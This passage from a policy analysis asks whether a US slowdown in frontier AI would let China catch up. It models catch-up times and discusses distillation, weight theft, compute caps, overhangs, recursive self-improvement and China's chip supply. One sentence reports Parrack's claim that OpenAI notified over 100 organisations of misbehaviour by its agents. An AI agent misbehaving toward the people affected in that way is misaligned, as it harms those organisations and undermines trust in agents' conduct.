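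A secret project might escape notice, but one as large as the scenario's would be hard to assemble. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 10% is 2 million, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the chips in China. Those chips are also a mixture from Nvidia, Huawei and at least nine smaller Chinese designers. Pooling even half of them would leave Chinese companies with much less compute to serve their customers. A smaller pool is more plausible and could still shorten the lag. Parrack puts pooling first among the objections to his own case for pacing, particularly if American companies could not pool their own chips in response.

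### Who uses AI more

The two countries' strategies differ most on the third kind of lead. JPMorganChase considers the United States ahead in frontier models but describes China as betting that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more in the end. If China is right, a six-month lead in frontier models may be worth little to a country that is slow to use them.

Compute should give the United States an advantage in deploying AI. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. RAND argued in 2025 that a shortage of chips limits China's ability to deploy AI widely at home and sell AI services abroad. Both arguments concern how much AI a country could run, though, rather than what its businesses do with it.

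Open-weight models also let China gain users and influence abroad without having the chips to serve them, since foreign users run the models on their own chips. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese models widely, though much of that use is hard to track. It attributed this to the models' low cost, near-frontier performance and freedom to customise. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* disputes the belief in Washington that chip design, cloud computing and frontier research can secure a lasting American advantage.

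There is less evidence on military use. A 2026 CNAS report, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), put China's models three to twelve months behind US models. It found them good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but said their energy consumption and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. More or better chips would help with both problems, so the compute gap may matter more in military use than a few months' lag in models.

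## What a US slowdown would do to the lead

Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and research, so the objection's second premise, that a US slowdown would not slow China, is too strong. If Chinese progress did not depend on American work, China would catch up during a US pause in about as many months as it is now behind. The dependence would make catching up take longer, but nobody has measured it well, so it is hard to say how much longer.

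A small model shows why the dependence matters. It is an illustration with round numbers and not a forecast. Let L be the capability lag in months. Let s be the American pace as a fraction of full speed, so that s is 1 without a slowdown and 0 in a pause. Let d be the share of China's progress that comes from following the American frontier. That share slows when the Americans slow, while the rest continues at full speed, so China's pace is (1 − d) + d·s. China gains on the United States at the difference between the two paces:

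(1 − d) + d·s − s = (1 − d)(1 − s)

China therefore catches up after L/((1 − d)(1 − s)) months. A convenient value for L is seven months, the average lag from 2023 to 2025.

| American pace | Months to parity if d = 0 | Months to parity if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause (s = 0) | 7 | 14 |
| Half speed (s = 0.5) | 14 | 28 |
| Three-quarters speed (s = 0.75) | 28 | 56 |

People who warn that China would overtake the US usually have in mind the top left-hand case, in which the US pauses and China does not. If the US runs at half speed instead, the time China needs to catch up doubles to 14 months. If half of China's progress also comes from following the US, that time doubles again to 28 months, which is long enough for many other things to change.

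The model assumes that the two countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, although the lag has varied between 4 and 14 months. It also assumes that China slows down as soon as the United States does, which is more doubtful. During a pause, Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models until they had learned all they could. In the worst case, China would still catch up after seven months, and its dependence would slow it only after that, when it had no one left to follow. A one-year pause would then leave China two and a half months ahead if d is 0.5, and five months ahead if d is 0.

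### Waiting before each new model

Most current proposals are milder than a pause. If the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's November outline stopped all US work while China continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would shrink to four or five months. The real loss from one wait would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If they worked at half speed for 90 days, the lead would shrink by about six weeks.

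Repeated waits would shrink the lead more than a single wait. If each generation of models takes six months of full-speed work and all work then stops for three months, the Americans do six months' work in nine. That makes s two-thirds, and China draws level after 21 months if d is 0 and 42 months if d is 0.5. If research continues at half speed during each wait, a generation takes seven and a half months and s is 0.8. China then draws level after 35 months if d is 0 and 70 months if d is 0.5.

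A fixed wait after each generation takes up a larger share of the time as generations get shorter. If AI did enough of the research to cut the work on a new generation to three months, a complete stop of three months after each would halve the American pace. This is partly intended, since the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. With d at 0, the formula would then give China 14 months to parity, but only if Chinese research had sped up as much as American research, which is doubtful because Chinese companies have far fewer chips.

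### How much China learns from American work

The most direct way to follow is distillation, in which a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains its own "student" model on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes what Reuters found in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

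Distillation cannot reproduce everything the teacher model can do, and the student model's developer still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If they are right, an American slowdown would do the most harm to the companies that rely most on distillation.

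The US government thinks the dependence is very large. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models since late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), described a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that hide a customer's location. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and believed it had significantly shortened their development times, but gave no estimate in months.

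In the advisory, the agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, although neither came out until later that year. They also wrote that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, so this data presumably helped only with the last weeks of training. Chinese labs may therefore pick up new skills very quickly, but Moonshot must already have had a strong model to add them to.

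*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's published counts of the traffic. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its counts cover different periods and only its own models. Even so, the volume of traffic seems a poor guide to d, since DeepSeek built one of the leading Chinese models with by far the fewest recorded exchanges. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores alone cannot separate these from the gains due to distillation.

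People in a position to know disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese AI. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts serve the interests of the people who gave them. China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. But the ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, so it did not deny that Chinese companies use it.

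The newsletter post *America First* asks for almost the same quantity as d, how much of a new foreign model is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models". It acknowledges that the evidence so far is mostly a few interesting tweets. It suggests that if the share is large, the United States might be able to slow AI worldwide by acting alone, much faster than by negotiating a treaty.

Distillation is only part of d. Chinese companies also use American models as tools. The US agencies wrote that MiniMax's programmers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write, analyse and improve the company's own software. A pause would stop these tools from improving, but the existing versions would still work.

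Published research also helps followers, but American labs learn from Chinese research too. DeepSeek invented MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a method of training by trial and error that needs less compute. *America First* notes that American labs have adopted several Chinese techniques. The formula leaves this out. If Chinese labs came close to the frontier or passed it, American labs could learn from them in the same way, which would make it harder for China to build a large lead.

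A published idea may also do little to close the gap. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* points out that a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold if a new trick helps both sides equally. Some tricks help the side with more compute more. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run but by 4 times in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. A Chinese lab that read about such a design would gain less from it than an American lab with more chips.

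Distillation passes on some of a model's skills over weeks or months, but a successful theft of its weights would reduce L to almost nothing in a day. The weights are the numbers that developers adjust during training, and anyone who copies them has the finished model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take it overnight, and he doubts the frontier labs are on course to protect themselves against a state. A thief would still need chips to run the model and the skill to improve it. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, China steals algorithmic secrets and model weights, yet never fully closes the gap.

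Because of these channels, the AI Futures Project argues that a US slowdown would also slow China. Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil, and Chinese spies would have worse algorithms and models to steal. The argument is sound only for models that nobody has built yet.

### The case that America can afford it

Parrack assumes that pacing AI development is good for safety and considers how it would affect American national security. Pacing could mean, for example, capping the compute used for research while leaving companies free to deploy AI. He concludes that the United States can do this without serious harm to its security, because its main advantage is its lead of several years in compute, not its lead of a few months in research.

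Parrack starts by estimating that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold advantage in compute over a Chinese rival makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an economic model for a different purpose, but the model gives a similar figure. In it, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes both human and AI researchers. With equal labour, 3.5 times the compute makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the additional chips also ran enough AI researchers to raise labour 3.5-fold, progress would be 3.5 times as fast, so Parrack's estimate is cautious.

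An American lab could therefore match its rival's research speed with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for customers, safety and security. Or it could put twice as much compute into research as the rival does, which Parrack expects would widen the lead. He adds that if China put half of its compute into research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for running AI as China would.

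The same relation gives an idea of how much a cap would slow research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a company that cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute and uses most of the difference to serve customers. That is a 70% cut, but by Parrack's estimate research would continue at a little over half its former speed. Research would slow further if the company also had to run fewer AI researchers.

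Parrack also argues that pacing might slow progress only a little, because haste causes accidents. He estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and he reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid such delays. But OpenAI lost most of this time while its competitors kept working, and a cap on compute would not by itself have made its test environments more secure. This part of the argument holds only if slower work comes with better testing.

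His estimate of research speed also allows a rough guess at d. If the Chinese lab's own research is only 1/1.9, or 53%, as fast as the American lab's, something else must make up the difference for it to stay a constant few months behind. If that all comes from following the Americans, d is about 0.47. But Chinese researchers may also use their chips better, in which case d is lower.

If the guess is right, though, Parrack underestimates how much compute the Americans need. A lab that slowed its research to its Chinese rival's pace would lose its lead, because the rival could still copy American work. With s at 0.53 and d at 0.47, a seven-month lead would disappear in about 28 months, after which the two might advance side by side. If the lab spent twice as much on research as its rival, the lead would last more than four years but still shrink. For the lead to grow, the Americans would also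 have to prevent most of the copying. Parrack's case therefore depends on security, which he argues pacing would give the labs time to improve.

#### Three objections

One of Parrack's three objections to his own proposal is that China might pool its compute when American companies could not. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, where China does this, the leading American company still has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese national project. By Parrack's estimate of research speed, the company's research would then be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as China's. The Americans could slow down by a fifth to a third before their research was slower than China's, compared with almost half if China does not pool. Chinese pooling would therefore leave the US room for mild pacing but not for a severe cap, unless American companies also pooled their compute.

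Another objection is that export controls might fail. This is the most serious one for Parrack, because he relies on compute to make up for lost research time. The AI Futures Project thought in 2025 that good enforcement could be the difference between a slight lead that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 and a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond. If China obtained as many chips as the United States, American labs would have no speed advantage to give up. An American cap that depends on controls would therefore need a clause that relaxes it if the controls stop working.

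The remaining objection is that the US might let China pull ahead by accident. American officials cannot see unreleased Chinese models, and their estimates of the lag differ by months even for released ones. Parrack's suggestion of spending twice as much on research as China leaves some margin for error. But the labs would have to know what China spends, and estimates of its total compute range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Labs that aimed for double the low figure would spend less than China if the high figure were correct. They would have to aim for more than double, or the government would need much better intelligence.

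### Chips or algorithms

Anthropic's December 2026 disclosures may seem to conflict with Parrack's confidence in compute. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated its training compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same compute or less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

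In May, Anthropic had put more weight on chips, writing that most gains in AI performance had historically come from using more compute. Both statements can be true if the sources of progress have changed, since Kaplan wrote about recent years and the May paper covered more than a decade. The difference matters for a slowdown because Chinese spies can steal algorithms but not data centres. If algorithms now matter most, a large lead in chips protects the United States less than it used to, and secrecy protects it more.

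Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On that view, the side with more chips finds new methods first, even if using those methods takes few chips. The United States could then recover faster than China after a slowdown, but it would have to keep the new methods secret for longer than it does now.

China might compensate with more researchers. In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousandfold increase in the number of top researchers speeds up progress only 25 times. If the benefit follows a simple power law, those figures imply that four times the talent would make research almost twice as fast, which is as much as Parrack expects from the American advantage in compute. The project was therefore too quick to dismiss a talent advantage of two to four times. It also doubts that China has such an advantage at all, since American labs recruit from the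 whole world, and this is a better argument.

### What happens when a pause ends

Companies would probably keep buying chips during a pause. The chips, and any new ideas for using them, would accumulate without producing better models, so progress would be unusually fast when the pause ended. People who study AI policy call this accumulation an overhang.

Suppose American labs pause for a year while their compute keeps growing. When they resume, they can train models with all the chips they would have had anyway, so they quickly recover the progress that comes from larger training runs. They don't recover the year of experiments that would have produced better algorithms. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. If so, a twelve-month pause would set the labs back by seven to ten months. They would regain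 the other two to five months of progress almost at once, with their first large training run.

An overhang therefore helps the American lead but is bad for safety. It recovers some of the lost time in a sudden jump, while a main purpose of slowing down is to give people time to understand each new model before the next. Lifting a cap on research has a similar effect. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example raised research from 19% back to 64% of its compute overnight, its research would become nearly twice as fast.

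Governments could prevent the jump by limiting chip purchases too, but the United States would then give up the advantage that Parrack's argument depends on. It seems better to lift the restrictions gradually. The government could do this by measuring the capabilities of frontier models and adjusting its compute limits accordingly, as the AI Futures Project suggests. The overhang may also be smaller than these figures imply, because investors may pay for fewer chips if companies cannot use them to build better models.

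### If AI speeds up its own development

All these calculations count every month equally, but the strongest argument against slowing down is that some months may matter more than others. The first country whose AI systems do most of the work of building their successors could pull ahead so quickly that its rivals never catch up. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, this process, called recursive self-improvement, is central to the debate over US technology controls.

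If AI progress became 25 times as fast, as in the AI Futures Project's model, a country that reached this stage three months before its rival would make more than six years' worth of progress, at today's speed, before the rival reached it. If China were seven months behind and did not slow down, a ten-month US pause would give it that three-month lead. The project wrote in 2025 that, in such conditions, small differences in how well Washington enforces its chip controls could decide whether the United States or China totally dominates the future. Small differences in the length of a US pause could also decide this.

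There is evidence that this process has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli argues instead that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration METR found, after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers.

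A country that falls behind also knows less about what is coming. With help from Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model before an American one, Beijing would have been the first to have a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. The United States would have learned of the danger from the attacks. A lab that slows its research also discovers each new risk later, so it has less warning if a less cautious rival encounters it first.

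Losing customers and researchers could make the lost time harder to recover. Customers may move to a better foreign model, which would reduce the revenue that pays for chips. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems may leave a lab that is no longer allowed to build them. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that Amodei's proposals would also weaken American open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Leavy reports that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. China could then supply the models on which other countries build, and also reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before the United States does.

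The commercial part of this case is weaker than the rest. A cap that moves compute from research to customers would increase revenue at first, because companies are short of chips to serve the customers they already have. Leavy's point about open-weight models is more about controlling releases than about the speed of research, and Congress could restrict either without the other. It is uncertain whether researchers would leave, since many signed the July letter asking for tools to slow down.

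The part about recursive self-improvement is much harder to answer. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that a slightly better model would give a country military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone expects the United States to control an AI powerful enough to make these irrelevant. These are good reasons not to treat a lead of a few months as decisive today, but they are weaker if several years of progress start to happen in a few months. Bauschard also accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

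A stronger reply is that fast self-improvement needs chips, and China has far fewer than the US. Labs would use them to run AI researchers and test those researchers' ideas, so a Chinese lab that automated its research first would speed up less than an American lab with the same model. This reply fails if software can improve itself rapidly without more compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which models how slower growth in compute would delay AI progress, assumes that compute is the bottleneck and acknowledges that its model would stop being accurate once such a software-only acceleration began.

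The size of the lead when AI can do most of the research therefore matters most. A pause longer than China's lag would be a gamble that its dependence, its shortage of chips, or both would keep it from catching up. Repeated waits during which research continues at half speed would use up the lead much more slowly. If generations lasted six months and China had no dependence, a year of such waits would shorten a seven-month lead by about two and a half months. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter measure, a 15% cap on research compute from January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", their term for runaway self-improvement, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to make AI safe and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

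## Where China gets its computing power

The argument that the United States can safely slow down depends on China staying short of chips, while the objection's third premise is that nobody can keep China short of them. To judge which is right, we need to know where China gets its chips. China's chip supply here means all the AI compute that companies headquartered in China can use on a given date. It includes chips they own or rent, in China or abroad, but not chips for phones and ordinary servers.

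Chinese companies get this compute in five ways. They import chips lawfully, buy chips made in China, order Chinese-designed chips from foreign foundries, smuggle chips in, and rent chips in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's spring 2026 total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents consists of about 460,000 from lawful imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 1.03 million rented abroad, and 904,000 from Chinese designers, including chips that foreign foundries made for them.

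Lawful imports and smuggling each provide about 16% of China's supply, Chinese designs 32% and rented chips 36%. Closing any one route completely would leave most of the supply intact. Restrictions also don't remove chips already in China, so except for rented chips, they affect only what China adds later. Buyers who lose one route also turn to another. When Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 for a few months in 2025, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips.

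### Licensed imports

American companies can sell AI chips to China if the chips fall below the legal performance limits or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a licence. ChinaTalk estimates that China has lawfully imported 460,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 395,000 to 570,000). It is more confident in this figure than in its others because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. The imports came in three phases as the limits tightened. About 63,000 arrived before October 2022, mostly as Nvidia A100s. Another 155,000 arrived over the next year as A800s and H800s, and about 245,000 after that, almost all as H20s.

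Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China could have more than tripled the total. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for such chips, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chip. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these sales would add up to roughly a million H100-equivalents.

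In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had American approval to buy them, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that none had shipped. The Daily Upside explained that Beijing had refused to approve the sales because it wanted to help Huawei and other domestic suppliers. On November 17 Nvidia said it would no longer ship these chips to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). These reports do not show whether a few shipments went through after May.

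Beijing was therefore the bottleneck on this route in 2026. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That was plausible then, since Washington had just approved the H200, but it is less plausible now that Beijing has turned down the H200 too, unless it is holding out for an even better chip.

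### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates the computing power of Chinese-designed chips at 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 of these, and chips from smaller designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, make up the rest. These figures rely on the manufacturers' specifications, by which a 910C equals 0.77 of an H100. But McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100. Using their figure would lower the total by about 110,000.

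Huawei is limited by manufacturing, not chip design. McGuire points out that the 910B and 910C are already among the most powerful chips made at 7 nanometres, a process Nvidia last used for the A100 of 2020. To do much better, Huawei needs a more advanced process, which SMIC cannot easily provide without better tools. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), SMIC is pushing its Dutch DUV machines beyond their intended limits, often with low and inconsistent yields (the share of chips that work). The chips Huawei planned for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C, which McGuire thinks may indicate manufacturing problems.

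However, the controls on chipmaking tools have gaps. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, notes that Japan and the Netherlands follow new American controls about six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. ASML can still legally sell China some DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips. American companies have also broken the rules. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), Applied Materials sent $126 million worth of equipment through South Korea to a blacklisted Chinese company in 2021 and 2022, and agreed in February 2026 to pay a penalty of twice that amount.

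China can process many wafers with these tools. American Affairs estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity is about 70,000 wafers a month and that the whole country's could approach 100,000 by the end of 2026. At 30 good dies (the individual pieces of silicon) per wafer, 100,000 wafers would yield three million dies a month. Phone processors and other products also use this capacity, but a small share of it would still supply more AI dies than Huawei can turn into finished chips. The tools therefore mainly limit how good each chip is, while a shortage of HBM limits how many Huawei can finish.

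### The memory bottleneck

Tiny vertical wires connect the layers in a stack of HBM, and one bad layer or joint can spoil the whole stack. If a stack has eight layers and each succeeds 96% of the time, about 72% of stacks work. If each succeeds 84% of the time, only about 25% do. The gap between SK Hynix and CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is about that wide. According to a Reuters report cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips work, compared with around 70% of SK Hynix's. Nvidia's H200 uses HBM3E.

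Huawei relied on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024 and 2025. Washington announced HBM controls on December 2, 2024, but gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China seven million stacks that month, and that earlier and other shipments brought China's total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each. They expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025. They also noticed that Beijing had asked in trade talks for looser controls on HBM, not for lithography machines or access to TSMC, which suggests that it also saw memory as the bottleneck.

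The shortage continued through 2026. By September, Huawei had raised the price of its new Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Reuters' sources cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Memory was expensive everywhere in 2026, so the price alone does not prove that the controls caused the shortage. But in late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source, which makes Huawei's output harder to predict.

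CXMT could change this fairly quickly. It planned to begin HBM3E production by the end of the year, and Patel and colleagues say Japanese suppliers can still sell it the equipment for the vertical wires. It also has enough money. Zhang (2026) reported in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was seven times the level of a year earlier. But the memory boom may delay the change, since ordinary memory sells at high prices and most HBM stacks still fail.

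American Affairs is more optimistic about China. It argues that the American strategy of blocking key technologies has failed, because the controls drove Chinese factories to buy domestic tools they would otherwise have avoided. It expects that half the tools in every new Chinese factory could be Chinese by 2028. But it also expects CXMT to produce mostly older types of HBM in 2026, and considers full independence from American technology still distant.

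### Two forecasts for Huawei

In late 2025, SemiAnalysis and the Council on Foreign Relations both forecast Huawei's output and used the results to argue for keeping the controls. Their figures for 2026 differ widely.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, chips | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, using Chinese HBM | — |
| McGuire, median case, chips | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
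| McGuire, high case, chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| McGuire, high case, share of Nvidia's computing power | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The often-quoted 4% and 2% come from McGuire's high case. In the median case, Huawei makes less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 1% in 2027. McGuire describes the high case for 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had already forecast slightly more than the high case. For 2026, SemiAnalysis is much more pessimistic about China than McGuire is. It expected that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs with enough memory, but would make at most 300,000 without foreign HBM. On McGuire's assumptions about Nvidia, 300,000 chips would provide about 0.6% as much computing power as Nvidia makes.

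Huawei is privately held and keeps its production figures secret, so neither forecast can be checked directly. The news from 2026 fits the lower figures better. China was not producing HBM in volume by late November, and a million chips with eight stacks each would need eight million stacks, four times what SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT. Huawei could have far exceeded SemiAnalysis's forecast if it found a large hidden supply, but its steep price rises would then be harder to explain.

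McGuire also seems not to have overestimated Nvidia's production. He assumed it would make 50% more chips in 2026, and Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October was 110% higher than a year earlier. This is only a partial check, because revenue also depends on prices and sales of networking equipment. Still, 4% looks more like an upper limit for 2026 than a central estimate.

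### Chips from foreign foundries

Chinese companies that TSMC may still supply can order chips openly, as Xiaomi does for its 3-nanometre phone processors. These orders are not for AI chips, but they leave more of SMIC's capacity for Huawei. Huawei, which TSMC may not supply, can get dies through a design firm that TSMC accepts as a customer. The firm places the order and passes the dies to Huawei.

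In 2024 SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei had obtained relatively few dies from TSMC through the designer Sophgo and others, and that SMIC made most of Huawei's AI dies. A year later Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and concluded that these had kept it supplied through 2024 and 2025. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so the chips in ChinaTalk's count contain about 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have made all of them, a possibility McGuire also raises.

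This route may therefore account for up to 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese design. If Huawei had enough memory to finish all 2.9 million dies, they would provide about a million H100-equivalents, but Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by mid-2026. What Huawei still gets from TSMC is uncertain. Patel and colleagues believe that shell companies order its network switches and server processors there. This is becoming harder for outsiders to check because Beijing has blacklisted the research firm TechInsights for reporting on Huawei designs made at TSMC. The main limit on these orders is the number of companies that can pass TSMC's customer checks while secretly buying for Huawei.

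TSMC also made nearly all the American chips that China has imported, smuggled or rented. Including the dies it made for Huawei, TSMC produced somewhere between two-thirds and nine-tenths of China's chip supply. But it made the American chips for customers such as Nvidia, so China could still import, smuggle or rent them even if TSMC refused every Chinese order.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated this total in two ways, from chips diverted out of the lawful supply chain and from chips sold in China, since every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

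The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that buyers diverted or could not account for about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. It guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

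The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells per year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, for a total of 700,000 chips. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values for each uncertain number, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the first estimate.

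About nine-tenths of the alleged diversion comes from two cases, neither proved in court. One is Megaspeed. In the other, US prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro went to a front company, but they specify only $510 million worth as having reached China. Averaging the two estimates may also make the range too narrow, because their errors cancel out less if both rely on some of the same press reports than if they are independent.

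Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent either. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI drew on the same study for its dealer estimate. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's powerful new Blackwells. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of the Supermicro case alone.

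Epoch AI estimates that chip smuggling into China tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The 805,000 Huawei Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2025 would have provided only slightly more computing power, about 550,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggling trend in 2026 is unclear because investigators have disrupted several major operations. Many dealers handle only dozens of chips at a time, so the main obstacle to smuggling large volumes is finding a company outside China that can order thousands of servers without arousing suspicion.

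### Remote access

With remote access, the chips stay outside China and the customer sends its code and data to them over the network. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, described such rentals as neither secret nor illegal. Tencent, for example, had agreed to rent 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, from a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. But selling chips to a company headquartered in China requires a licence wherever the chips go, as BIS confirmed the same month, Tolomia (2026) reported.

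Chinese companies can use rented chips to train models as well as to serve customers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. That is evidence against ChinaTalk's doubts about using rented chips for large training runs, since the distance to China matters little if all the chips in a run are in one place.

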